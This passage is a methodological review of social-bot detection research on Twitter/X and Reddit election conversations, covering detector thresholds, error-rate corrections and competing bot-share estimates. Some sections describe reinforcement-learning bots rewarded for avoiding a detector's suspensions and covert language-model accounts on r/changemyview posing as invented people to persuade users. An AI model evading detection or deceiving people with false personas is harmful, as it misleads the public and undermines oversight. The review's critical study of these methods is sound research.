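This calculation assumes the detector's probabilities are accurate for its training accounts, which is probably not exactly true because the detector averages several classifiers. The true share of bots in the 2020 conversation is also unknown. Still, unless that share was close to 80%, a cut-off of 0.5 probably labelled too many people as bots.

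### The builders' reply

Botometer's builders agree that researchers misuse thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser quote a warning on the tool's website against setting "some arbitrary threshold score" and treating everything above it as a bot. The builders consider scores better for describing populations than for judging individual accounts, which is why Yang and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of scores.

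Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against comparing groups by their score distributions. When they plotted the scores of several sets of accounts, each with exactly 15% bots, the distributions had different shapes. Even the groups that contained only people differed. A group with higher scores may therefore contain more bots, or its members may just post in another language or rarely post.

The two sides largely agree that researchers should check the labels on their own data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend examining a sample of both bot-labelled and human-labelled accounts by hand, repeating the scoring over time, and publishing the identifiers of accounts labelled as bots. Ng and Carley report no such check of their 2020 election accounts. Hand checking, however, assumes that people are good at recognising bots, and Hays and colleagues note that there is little solid evidence that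 they are.

The builders also point out that they retrain their detectors. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020), they acknowledge that a detector is limited by its training data and easily misses unfamiliar kinds of bot. That year's version of Botometer used separate classifiers for different kinds of bot, such as spammers and fake followers. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it performed better than the one they had tested, but think the problems with other languages and changing scores remained.

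Hays and colleagues are more pessimistic about retraining. They found that simple rules could separate each kind of bot from people, but could also identify which dataset a bot came from, even among bots of the same kind. Each dataset therefore seems to cover a narrow group of bots, and adding more datasets collected in the same way may not help much.

*Botometer 101* (2022), a guide to the detection tool Botometer, makes the builders' best argument for detection, which is that bots can distort a study's results if researchers do nothing about them. Treating every account as a person is also a way of labelling accounts, and it mislabels every bot.

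The sceptics' evidence does not rule out every comparison between bots and people. A large difference that appears with several detectors and at several thresholds is probably not just an error in one of them. The finding that bot-labelled accounts post far more than others nearly meets this standard, but it is partly circular because some detectors use activity to identify bots. The difference in themes that Ng and Carley report comes from one detector at one threshold. It may be real on Twitter but needs confirmation, and the Reddit labels are too poor to support it there.

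### What Botometer's query logs add

Botometer began as BotOrNot in 2014, and by 2020 it was the bot detector social scientists used most. Live scoring ended in mid-2023, so researchers can no longer run it on a current election.

Elmas studied the tool's records from September 2020 to June 2023, which contain about 251 million queries on 99 million accounts. Most queries came from researchers and software checking long lists of accounts. Elmas removed users who had made more than 500 queries in a day or who worked at machine speed. This left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts. Presumably, people who had seen something suspicious made most of these checks.

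Of these accounts, 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower and 16.5% scored 0.8 or higher. The other 52% fell in between, where the label depends on the threshold. The sample may resemble the disputed accounts in an election conversation, but it isn't typical of Twitter, since someone had a reason to check each account.

In the logs, behaviour also does not change steadily as the score rises. The typical share of retweets among an account's posts rose from 28% for the lowest scores to 57% at around 0.6, then fell to 13% for scores of 0.95 and above. A study with a threshold of 0.5 could therefore find that bots mainly retweet, while one limited to the highest scores could find the opposite. Replies fell from 41% of posts to 2% across the whole range, so the Brazilian result, in which the highest-scoring accounts turned mostly to replies, looks unusual.

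Elmas then found that, by August 2026, the platform had suspended 22.3% of the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. It had suspended 12.1% of a general sample of 5,000 checked accounts, or 12.9% after Elmas adjusted for how the sample was drawn. The difference remained after Elmas accounted for bot score, followers, activity, political content in the profile and the period of the check.

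Accounts with higher scores were also more likely to be suspended, with rates from 6.5% to 23.3% across the score range. This supports the builders' claim that the scores are informative. But a suspension does not confirm that an account was automated, as the suspended supersharers show, and more than three-quarters of the accounts that drew collective suspicion had not been suspended.

Political terms and slogans were more common among checked accounts than among Twitter accounts in general. People checked fan accounts relatively rarely, though these often post repetitively and in large volumes. Elmas suggests people may be reacting to what an account promotes rather than to how automated it looks, though they may just come across political accounts more often. If the first explanation is right, labels based on public suspicion would make bots look more political than they are.

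### Bots that learn to avoid detection

Most detector tests use bots whose behaviour is fixed. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that use reinforcement learning, changing their behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. The data came from a five-day experiment on a specially built social network. An earlier team had recruited 225 Americans for the experiment, but only 86 actively took part.

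The network also contained 80 bots in four campaigns, each promoting a position on a subject such as a wealth tax or the safety of genetically modified food. Each campaign started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve. The software controlling the bots earned rewards when a bot gained human followers or moved other accounts' posts towards the campaign's position, and a penalty when the network's detector suspended a bot. It could change how often the bots posted, their tone and which reserve accounts it activated.

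At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they thought were bots. La Gatta and colleagues graded these reports with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported accounts that were bots with the share of bots that people reported. A perfect score is 1. Men averaged 0.454 and women 0.435, a difference that was not statistically significant. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and others 0.153. Participants with at least a master's degree scored 0.068 and those with less education scored 0.542, though the less educated group had just 14 members.

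The differences between groups may not hold elsewhere, because the study had few participants and nearly all were graduates. The low overall scores are a problem for bot research because many training sets rely on people's judgements for their labels. If people can't recognise bots that adapt, retraining detectors on hand-labelled accounts will not fully solve the problem. Combining people's reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than using either alone.

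Language models make bots even harder to label because they weaken any detector that relies on wording. Elmas describes a proposal to use an account's history, which is harder to fake than its posts. But an operator can still get a genuine history by buying or hijacking an old account, as may have happened with one of the Spamouflage accounts.

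## How large the automated share is

Estimates of the share of accounts in an election conversation that are bots range from under 1% to 43%. The true share may vary between elections, but much of the range must come from differences in method, because two teams that studied the 2018 US midterms estimated 8% and 21%.

### The main estimates

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) collects earlier figures for Twitter, including Bessi and Ferrara's for the 2016 US election. *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019) measured the automated share for the 2018 midterms, as did Schuchard and Crooks. The most recent figure, for the 2026 Georgia governor's race, comes from Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of online manipulation, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Twitter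 and Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of an agreement to buy the company, gave competing figures in 2022 for Twitter's daily users in general.

| Conversation | Platform | Who measured it | Detector and threshold | Share of accounts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 US election, September–October | Twitter | Bessi and Ferrara | Botometer, 0.5 | 14.4% | 18.45% |
| 2018 US midterms, 6 October–19 November | Twitter | Luceri and colleagues | Botometer, 0.3 | 21.1% | 30.6% |
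| 2018 US midterms, 10 October–6 November | Twitter | Schuchard and Crooks | Any of three detectors; 0.8 for the two that give scores | 7.95% | 13.23% |
| 2020 US election, 3–9 November | Twitter | Ng and Carley | Their own, 0.5 in effect | 29.45% | Not reported |
| 2020 US election, 3–9 November | Reddit | Ng and Carley | Their own, 0.5 in effect | 35.04% | Not reported |
| 2020 US election, December 2019–February 2021 | Twitter | Ng and Carley | BotHunter, 0.7 | 43% | Not reported |
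| Seven events, 2018–2021 | Twitter | Ng and Carley | BotHunter, 0.7 | 21.9% on average | Not reported |
| Daily users, late 2021 | Twitter | Twitter | Internal review of a sample | Under 5% (false or spam) | Not reported |
| Daily users, 2022 | Twitter | Musk's team | Botometer, threshold unclear | At least 10% | Not reported |
| Georgia governor's race, 2026 | X | Cyabra | Its own method | Not reported | Up to 25% of replies (inauthentic) |

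None of these figures is corrected for mislabelled accounts. *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* labels the highest-scoring tenth of accounts as bots, which gives 10% whatever the true share is, so it provides no estimate of its own for that year's election.

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies of the midterms show how much can depend on the threshold. Botometer labelled 21.1% of accounts as bots at a threshold of 0.3, but only 3.80% at the 0.8 that Schuchard and Crooks used. They chose a strict threshold to find accounts that were almost certainly bots, and they accept that it missed others. In a test that Ferrara reprints, Botometer recognised every account in a set of political bots at 0.5, but only 38% at 0.8.

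The two teams also searched for different tweets. Luceri and colleagues used five general terms, such as "midterm" and "elections". Schuchard and Crooks added party slogans, such as "BlueWave" and "maga", and the accounts of candidates in close races. The accounts in Schuchard and Crooks's dataset averaged about 14 tweets each, compared with fewer than three in Luceri's, so the two datasets probably contain different kinds of people as well as different numbers of bots. Neither team tried both sets of search terms, so nobody knows how much of the gap the terms explain.

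For the 2020 election, Ng and Carley estimated the automated share on Twitter at 29.45% with their own detector and 43% with BotHunter. The choice of detector may explain much of this difference, but the datasets also differ. The lower figure comes from a single week of data, while the higher one comes from more than 14 months of data that is only partly about the election, because the search terms included QAnon slogans and #BlackLivesMatter.

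The 2016 figure is probably too high for the conversation as a whole. Bessi and Ferrara could score only the 50,000 most active accounts, of which Botometer labelled 14.4% as bots. They assumed that the same proportion held for the other 2.7 million, which gave them about 400,000 bots. But Botometer treats heavy posting as one sign of automation, so it would probably have labelled a smaller share of the less active accounts as bots.

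Suspensions can make an estimate too low. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) cites a study that found about 31,000 bots among 245,000 accounts, or 13%. Those accounts had discussed both the 2016 and the 2018 elections, so the group excludes any bot that Twitter removed in between. In Luceri and colleagues' midterm data, Botometer could not score 3.5% of the accounts, nearly all of which Twitter had suspended. If all the unscored accounts were bots, the bot share would rise from 21.1% to 24.6%.

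Estimates for Twitter as a whole also leave accounts out. The often-quoted 2017 estimate of 9 to 15% covers only English-language accounts with more than 200 tweets in total and more than 90 in the previous three months. Many fake followers rarely post, so they would not qualify.

### Few accounts, many posts

Every study in the table that reports both shares found that bots had a larger share of posts than of accounts. The difference can be large. In Schuchard and Crooks's data, the accounts that DeBot flagged were 0.64% of the total but posted 5.05% of the tweets. However, the bots in the MacronLeaks campaign posted less per account than the people did.

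During Britain's 2024 general election, the campaign group Global Witness searched Twitter for accounts that might be bots. It collected up to 500 tweets for each of a set of hashtags, mostly about migration and climate change, and looked for accounts with at least three warning signs of automation. One sign had to be very heavy posting, and the others included retweeting more than 90% of the time and having a username that ended in a long string of digits. After Global Witness removed accounts that seemed to belong to real people, ten were left.

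Those ten accounts had posted more than 60,000 tweets in the few weeks since the prime minister called the election. It would take 12,000 people posting five tweets each to produce 60,000. The ten accounts could therefore noticeably change the automated share of posts in a national conversation without visibly changing the automated share of accounts.

Global Witness selected these accounts partly for how much they posted, so they are not typical bots. Some of their tweets may not have been about the election. Global Witness also cites an estimate that people had viewed the tweets 150 million times, but one person can account for many of those views.

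The estimated automated share is higher still for links. According to Ferrara, the Pew Research Center found in 2018 that suspected bots had posted 66% of the tweeted links to popular websites. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active people. A fairly small number of bots could have produced these results, since sharing links is easy to automate.

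Cyabra's figure for Georgia is a peak share of replies. The company told WSB-TV that as many as one in four replies on X came from inauthentic accounts during periods that included debate week. If those accounts replied three times as often as everyone else, they would make up only 10% of the accounts that replied.

"Inauthentic" does not mean automated either. Cyabra found that hundreds of the accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, but did not establish who ran them or why they attacked both candidates. WSB-TV gives no error rate for the method. The figure justifies a closer look at the replies in that race, but comparing it with the older percentages can't show that bots have become more common.

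### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" in the last quarter of 2021. Twitter counted accounts as active users if they had logged in, or otherwise identified themselves, and used the service. The company got the figure by reviewing a sample of accounts, according to a court filing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022).

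Elon Musk had agreed to buy Twitter, but announced in July 2022 that he no longer wanted to, and Twitter sued him. *Doubts cast over Elon Musk's Twitter bot claims*, a BBC story reposted by SLPI, reports that Musk claimed in his countersuit that a third of the visible accounts his team had assessed were fake, and that at least 10% of daily users were therefore bots.

Musk's team had used Botometer. Twitter objected that the tool and the company measured different things, and pointed out that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account 4 out of 5, or "highly likely to be a bot". The rating had since dropped to 1.2, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck. One wrongly labelled account does not refute an estimate for a whole population, but the change in its rating is another example of how unstable the scores can be.

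Musk complained that Twitter checked only 100 accounts a day, Fortune (2022) reported in August. But that adds up to about 9,200 accounts over a quarter, and an estimate of 5% from a random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, so the sample size was not a serious weakness. Reviewers' mistakes matter more, because a bot that looks human to a reviewer goes uncounted however large the sample is.

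The two sides also divided by different totals. Suppose 100 users log in one day and 25 of them post. If five of the accounts are fake and all five post, fake accounts make up 5% of daily users but 20% of the accounts that post. Twitter's estimate could therefore be right even if a fifth of the accounts in an election conversation were bots. Twitter also counted false and spam accounts rather than bots, a category that may include some accounts people run by hand and exclude harmless bots.

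Musk's personal experience was probably a poor guide. He had 96 million followers at the time, and Fortune (2022) noted that people who build bots often program them to follow popular users so that they blend in. The creators of Botometer doubted that a single percentage was worth arguing over. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), they wrote that they had seen "a broad spectrum of behaviors mixing the characteristics of bots and people", so any count depends on how one defines a bot.

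Musk bought the company before the case came to trial, so no court decided which figure was right. Ng and Carley have since described their average of about 20% as consistent with Musk's 2022 estimate of 20%. This agreement adds little support for that figure, because Musk was talking about Twitter's users in general, while Ng and Carley counted accounts that had posted about particular events. In his countersuit, Musk also claimed only that the share was at least 10%.

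### Correcting for detector errors

If a detector's error rates are known, one can work back from the measured share to the true one. The measured share has two parts, the real bots that the detector catches and the people it mislabels:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

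Suppose that 12% of the accounts in a conversation are bots and that the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Out of every 100 accounts, it correctly labels 9.6 bots and wrongly labels 17.6 people. The study therefore reports that 27% of accounts are bots, more than twice the true share, and only 35% of its "bots" are bots. Putting the measured share into the formula recovers the right answer:

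(0.272 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.072 / 0.6 = 0.12

With a specificity near 80%, the same detector would label about 20% of users as bots even in a conversation that had none. This is a problem for Ng and Carley's suggestion that analysts treat 20% as a baseline and watch for manipulation when an event exceeds it. They add that BotHunter has continued to label about 20% of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025. Bots may have stayed at a fifth of users, but false positives at that rate would also produce a figure near 20% wherever bots were rare.

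The automated share also varied widely between the events behind the baseline. It averaged 21.9% over the seven events, plus or minus 9.8 points, so a result of 25 or 30% would not be unusual. If that average gives each event equal weight, the six events other than the US election averaged about 18%.

Ferrara concludes from earlier studies that about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts are spam or bots, and considers the estimates reliable because the studies report accuracy above 80% and often above 90%. That accuracy isn't enough when bots are rare. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a measured share of 12.5% corresponds to a true share of only about 3%. The source of the 12.5% is also unclear, since the four account shares Ferrara describes average about 16%. Three of the four come from political events, where bots may be more common than on Twitter as a whole.

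The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it, and these vary from one group of accounts to another. Ferrara reprints results from a 2022 test of Botometer on several sets of labelled accounts, at a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows what the true share would be if Botometer labelled 30% of the accounts in some conversation as bots and its error rates were the same there as in the test:

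| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if Botometer reports 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kaiser" | 87% | 75% | 8% |
| Accounts that Botometer users had reported as mislabelled | 82% | 81% | 17% |
| Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 80% | 65% | Impossible (below zero) |
| TwiBot-20 | 30% | 78% | 100% |

The third result is impossible because a detector with a specificity of 65% would label 35% of accounts as bots even if none were. A result below zero or above 100% shows that the error rates from the test do not apply to the conversation. A result between those limits might be just as wrong, but the arithmetic would not show it.

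Detection rates varied even more in an older test, where an earlier version of Botometer recognised more than 90% of the accounts in most sets of spam bots but only 2.75% of a group called the Bursty Bots. To correct an estimate of the automated share, researchers therefore need to measure error rates in the conversation under study by checking a random sample of its accounts by hand.

### The 2020 Reddit figure

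Ng and Carley's Reddit figure is hard to reconcile with their own test of the detector. Bots made up 75% of the Reddit accounts in the test, and the detector's accuracy was 35.68%. Accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity in proportion to the numbers of bots and people, so:

0.75 × sensitivity + 0.25 × specificity = 0.3568

One equation can't determine two unknowns, but it does limit them. A detector that is better than chance labels a larger share of bots than of people as bots, which means that sensitivity is greater than 1 − specificity. Specificity must then be greater than 1 − sensitivity. Putting that into the equation gives:

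0.75 × sensitivity + 0.25 × (1 − sensitivity) < 0.3568

0.25 + 0.5 × sensitivity < 0.3568

sensitivity < 0.214

A better-than-chance detector that fits the test results would therefore catch at most about 21% of bots and mislabel a smaller percentage of people. Even if every account were a bot, it would label at most about 21% of accounts as bots. Yet the detector labelled 35.04% of the Reddit accounts in the election data as bots.

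The size of the test set does not explain this, because with 667 accounts, chance could have moved the accuracy by about four percentage points either way. A better-than-chance detector that reports 35% bots would need an accuracy above 42.5% on the test set.

Either the detector was worse than chance on Reddit, or its error rates on the election accounts differed from those in the test. If it was worse than chance, the true share of bots could be almost anything. A sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 65% fit the test result and would mean that about 3% of the election accounts were bots. A sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 53% fit equally well and would mean that 71% were.

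The detector's error rates may well have been different on the election accounts, because both the bots and the people in the test came from Reddit users' complaints. Bots that draw many complaints may have little in common with covert political bots, and people who report bots may not post like other users. If the detector was more accurate on the election accounts, 35% could be close to the truth, but no published evidence shows that it was.

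The detector's test results are compatible with the 29.45% bot share measured on Twitter in 2020, but also with any true share from zero to 36%. On the accounts from the 2018 midterms, 84% of which were bots, the detector was 85.23% accurate. If it reached that accuracy by catching 82% of the bots and mislabelling no people, the true share in 2020 was 36%. If it caught 88% of the bots and mislabelled 29.45% of the people, the 2020 conversation contained no bots. A published sensitivity and specificity for each test set would have ruled out many of the possibilities in between.

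### Comparing Reddit with Twitter

Ng and Carley conclude from the higher percentage of bots on Reddit that bots' election discussion "is focused on Reddit". If the 2,449 Reddit accounts were a random sample, the margin of error on their percentage would be about two points. Twitter's would be negligible, because it is based on more than a million accounts. The 5.6-point gap would therefore be too large to be due to chance.

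The difference between the platforms could easily be due to detector error, though. Suppose that 15% of the accounts on each platform were bots and that the detector caught 80% of them on both. If it correctly identified 79.5% of the humans on Twitter and 72.9% on Reddit, it would report roughly the bot shares that Ng and Carley found, 29.45% and 35.04%. That difference of less than seven points would be unsurprising, given that Reddit supplied so few of the training accounts and provides less information about each user. The detector's overall accuracy differed by far more than that between Reddit and every Twitter test set.

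Nearly all the accounts in this data were on Twitter, which had about 406 times as many bot-labelled accounts as Reddit and about 525 times as many human-labelled ones. The percentages therefore would not show that bots focused on Reddit, even if every label were correct. At most, they could support the claim that an account discussing election fraud on Reddit was somewhat more likely to be a bot than one doing so on Twitter.

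A researcher can't tell where bots focus their election discussion without knowing what else they post. If 10% of bots' posts on Reddit and 2% of their posts on Twitter were about the election, it would be fair to say they focused on Reddit, even though Twitter has many more bots. Ng and Carley collected only posts about the election and the protests that followed, so these percentages can't be calculated from their data.

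## What bots on Reddit do

The fullest record of what Reddit's bots post comes from Sun and colleagues, and it mainly covers openly automated accounts. Reddit users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated comments, and two public websites have ranked accounts by counting these replies as votes. Sun and colleagues took the accounts with at least ten votes, which gave them their 3,389 bots.

On Reddit, "bot" usually means a tool or a running joke. One bot enforces a subreddit's rules, another sends reminders, and another writes mock-Shakespearean dialogue. Users have written a code of conduct for bots, the "Bottiquette". Research on Twitter more often uses the word for accounts that pretend to be people.

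### Eighteen types

To sort the bots into types, Sun and colleagues calculated 33 features of each account, such as the hours at which it posted, how many subreddits it used and how varied its vocabulary was. They kept the 23 most informative features and ran a clustering program, which put bots with similar features in the same group. To choose the number of groups, they used the silhouette score, which for a single bot is:

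s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the bot's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A bot with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.25. Sun and colleagues settled on 18 groups, with an average score of 0.245, so the types overlap a good deal. A second clustering method gave similar groups, which suggests that the groups are not just a product of the first method.

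Some types of bot specialise in a subject, such as gaming, technology or politics. Four types do moderation and utility work. Another type is conversational. Many of these bots ran on GPT-2 and talked to one another in subreddits set up for that purpose, such as r/SubSimulatorGPT2.

### A decline that began before 2023

The oldest bot account in the data dates from December 2005, six months after Reddit launched. The number of bots grew fastest between 2017 and 2021, peaked during the coronavirus pandemic and began to shrink at the start of 2022. Reddit announced more than a year later that it would charge for data access, so the charges cannot have started the decline. They did disrupt the remaining bots, which started almost no new threads for a time after the charges took effect. Activity then partly recovered, but fell again through 2024 and 2025.

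The decline in comments disappears if AutoModerator is included. AutoModerator has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015, roughly 150,000 a day, and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the data combined. Volunteer moderators configure it for their own subreddits, so a researcher who counts automated posts in an election thread without removing AutoModerator will count reminders about the rules as bot activity.

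Sun and colleagues warn that they probably undercounted covert, malicious bots, which may delete their accounts before collecting ten votes. They also caution against concluding that automation on Reddit has decreased, because language models may have made bots harder to recognise, and users would then vote on fewer of them. Bots that only vote, send private messages or collect data leave no posts to study.

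### What the politics bots did

Sun and colleagues classed a post as political if it concerned politicians, elections, policy debates, world affairs or religion as a public issue. The politics bots commented more often shortly before the access charges took effect and for some months afterwards. They encouraged users to stop posting and voting to protest the charges. Much of their activity moved to subreddits for adult content, including one that Reddit later banned for hosting misogynistic material.

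These bots called for action, which Ng and Carley's 2024 study associates with people. The protest was about Reddit itself, so it is weak evidence about elections, but it shows that some operators use bots to mobilise people. Sun and colleagues do not report what the politics bots posted about candidates or voting.

### What a "bad bot" vote records

The 2020 study's figure of 35.04% comes from a detector whose examples of Reddit bots were the 500 accounts at the top of a "bad bot" ranking. Users vote by replying "bad bot" to a comment, usually because it annoyed them, perhaps with an unwanted spelling correction or an overused joke. The vote does not mean that the bot was political or deceived anyone, and a covert bot that passes for an ordinary voter gets no votes. Ng and Carley acknowledge a different problem, that users may copy one another's votes.

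The human examples are also unusual, because they are the users who had reported the bots. For their earlier detector, Ng and Carley used a Reddit set of the same size. They took its human examples from five subreddits that generally require careful writing, and checked by hand that these users seemed human. Neither group is much like partisans who paste slogans into election threads.

The earlier detector also labelled any account with "bot" in its name as a bot, without further analysis. Ng and Carley report that information of this kind was enough to classify 87% of the Reddit accounts. They probably mean 87% of the bots, or about 435, because 87% of all 667 accounts would be 580, more than the number of bots.

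The 2024 detector has no rule that looks for "bot" in usernames, and its username classifier cannot tell whether a name contains the word. If the two sets of accounts are similar, searching for "bot" would have found about 435 of the 500 bots, whereas the 2024 detector found at most 238. But the search would be useless against covert bots, whose operators have no reason to put "bot" in the name.

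A detector trained on these labels should be good at recognising openly automated accounts and poor at recognising covert ones. It may also mistake people for bots if they post the same text repeatedly. Suppose that 1,000 accounts take part in an election discussion, and that the detector has the following invented error rates:

| Accounts | Number | Labelled bots |
|---|---|---|
| Openly automated bots | 10 | 9 |
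| Covert political bots | 40 | 4 |
| People who paste the same text repeatedly | 50 | 20 |
| Other people | 900 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 |

The detector labels 6% of the accounts as bots, close to the true figure of 5%. Yet 47 of those 60 accounts belong to people, and only four are covert political bots. The themes of the "bot" group would mostly be people's themes, weighted toward whatever people often copy and paste. If people pasted claims about mail-in ballots more often than calls to protest, that alone could produce the contrast that Ng and Carley found on Reddit.

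### Detecting political accounts by their behaviour

Hurtado, Ray and Marculescu (2019), in *Bot Detection in Reddit Political Discussion*, looked for political accounts using the timing of their comments and the connections between the subreddits they posted in, according to Ng and Carley. This method does not depend on users' complaints or on what an account writes about.

One way to measure timing is burstiness, which Sun and colleagues calculated for their bots from the gaps between posts:

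B = (standard deviation − mean) / (standard deviation + mean)

An account that posts exactly once an hour has a standard deviation of zero, so B is −1. Random timing gives a value near 0, and bunched posts give one closer to 1. If an account posts five comments a minute apart and a sixth almost four hours later, the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 236 minutes. The mean is 48, the standard deviation is 94 and B is 0.32. Values near −1 suggest a timer. High values are harder to interpret, because people also post in bursts when they open the site.

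*TrollMagnifier* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2022) looks for state-run trolls, whether or not they use software. It started with 335 of the accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and searched for others that behaved like them, using clues such as threads with identical titles and the pattern of an account's comments. It flagged 1,248 more accounts, about two-thirds of which had some other suspicious feature, such as a creation date shared with a known troll or a later suspension.

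This method fits the view that aims belong to operators, because it searches for accounts that may share an operator. But it finds accounts that resemble those already exposed, so it may miss accounts whose operators have different habits. Neither method estimates how many accounts in Reddit's election conversations are bots.

### Reddit and X during the war in Ukraine

A comparison of the two platforms in 2022 put them in the opposite order from the 2020 election study. Xu, Sasahara and colleagues (2024), in *A multidisciplinary framework for deconstructing bots' pluripotency in dualistic antagonism*, studied posts about the war in Ukraine around the time of the killings of civilians in Bucha. Bot-labelled accounts were a majority on X and a minority on Reddit:

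| | Accounts | Labelled bots | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, English | 100,084 | 65% | Botometer, threshold 0.7 |
| X, Japanese | 27,148 | 78% | Botometer, threshold 0.7 |
| Reddit, English | 176,539 | 20% | An open-source spam-bot detector |
| Reddit, German | 3,570 | 24% | An open-source spam-bot detector |

The percentages for X and Reddit come from different detectors, so they are not comparable. The Reddit detector uses six features, including an account's age, its karma and how much its timing and wording vary. The X figures also cover only 100,084 of the 554,303 English-language users, because Xu and colleagues kept only accounts with retweet links to at least three others in the same core group.

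The labels on X look especially doubtful. Xu and colleagues describe the three most retweeted accounts in the English data as bots, but these belonged to the newspaper *The Kyiv Independent*, Ukraine's foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba and the journalist Olga Tokariuk. A newspaper or a minister's office may well use scheduling software, which would make the account partly automated. But readers who see that most accounts in a wartime conversation are "bots" will not expect the word to include a foreign minister's account.

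On Reddit, the accounts that received the most replies were labelled as bots. Bots were also central to the network of accounts that replied in the same places within a short time of one another. Xu and colleagues conclude that bots acted as hubs for spreading messages. But they do not mention removing moderation bots, so some of the hubs could be accounts like AutoModerator.

Xu and colleagues also used Google's Perspective tool to measure how hostile the accounts' language was, after translating the German comments into English. Among German-language accounts that supported Ukraine, those labelled as bots were more hostile than those labelled as human. They suggest that bots may be important spreaders of hostile content on Reddit. They did not measure how often either group posted false claims or called for action, so the study does not test Ng and Carley's contrast.

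### Accounts run with language models

The best-known experiment with covert language-model accounts on Reddit took place on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used such accounts to post more than 1,700 comments. Some of the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The subreddit's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

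A draft summary reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as comments by ordinary users. The researchers decided not to publish after widespread criticism of the experiment's ethics, so the claim never received the scrutiny a full paper would get. The experiment still weakens the argument that moderators and voting limit covert bots, because the accounts lasted for months in a community with active moderators and users who read arguments closely.

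Two offline tests from 2025 measured how well models could imitate Reddit's partisans. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) used 2016 threads from r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, the main subreddits for supporters of the two presidential candidates. They removed the last comment from a thread and had GPT-4 write a replacement, using four versions of the prompt. One included the real author's comments from 2015, two included an invented comment for or against the subreddit's candidate, and the fourth gave no history.

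GPT-4 generated supportive comments much more readily than opposing ones. More than half of its comments favoured the candidate when the prompt included an invented supporter's history, but fewer than 30% opposed the candidate when it included an invented opponent's history. With real histories, almost none of the comments opposed the candidate, even though 22% of the histories from Trump's subreddit and 11% of those from Clinton's were hostile to the candidate.

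Cirulli and colleagues could not easily tell generated comments from real ones by reading samples. However, the two kinds formed clearly separate clusters when another model converted each comment into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. That may help detect generated comments, but the researchers already knew which comments were generated, and all of those came from one model.

The test had some weaknesses. GPT-4 also classified the comments' politics, so any bias it had could affect both stages. The invented Trump supporter said "we need Trump back" and praised the economy under him, which makes no sense in a thread from 2016. The model is also long out of date. Its tendency to avoid disagreement probably came from its training as a helpful assistant, and a bot operator can now choose among many models or train one to argue.

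In the second test, reported in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) did train a model this way, using LLaMA-2, a small open model from 2023, and exchanges from 16 subreddits, many of them political. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments without knowing whether a person or the model had written each reply. On a five-point scale for how human the replies seemed, the model averaged 3.87 and real users averaged 3.71. With so few raters and comments, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that even a small and now dated model could write replies that passed as human.

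### Signs of model use in r/politics

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The data contain 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, excluding AutoModerator and the forum's own moderation bot.

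To allow for seasonal changes, they compared the change around that date with the change a year earlier:

effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

They used four signs of model use: longer comments, more passive verbs, a low score from an OpenAI program that estimates whether a human wrote the text, and low perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable a text of N words is to a language model:

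perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ))

P(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th word. The perplexity is 4 if every word had a probability of 1 in 4, and 100 if every word had a probability of 1 in 100. Text written by a model tends to be more predictable and so to have lower perplexity.

After ChatGPT's release, people who commented less often began to write longer and more predictable comments, while the most active tenth changed much less. Political differences also grew, mainly among the less active users. Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with that of speeches in Congress. Liberal users' comments moved about 0.003 to the left and conservative users' comments about 0.003 to the right. The shift is tiny on that scale, but most comments score close to zero, and the researchers calculate that it would move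 a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

The comments that looked most model-written tended to move towards the politics of whatever they were replying to. GPT-4 similarly tended to agree in the 2016 threads. The finding supports the view that automation mostly amplifies what people already say, though here in new words instead of by reposting. Hostile language declined slightly over the same period, even in comments that looked human-written.

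Wang and colleagues classified the 30% of comments with the lowest human scores as "LLM-assisted" (written with help from a large language model), so the share is 30% by definition and does not show how much of r/politics was model-written. The average comment had a human score of 28.6%, although most of the study period came before ChatGPT existed. The score is therefore clearly not the probability that a person wrote a comment, though it may be useful for tracking changes.

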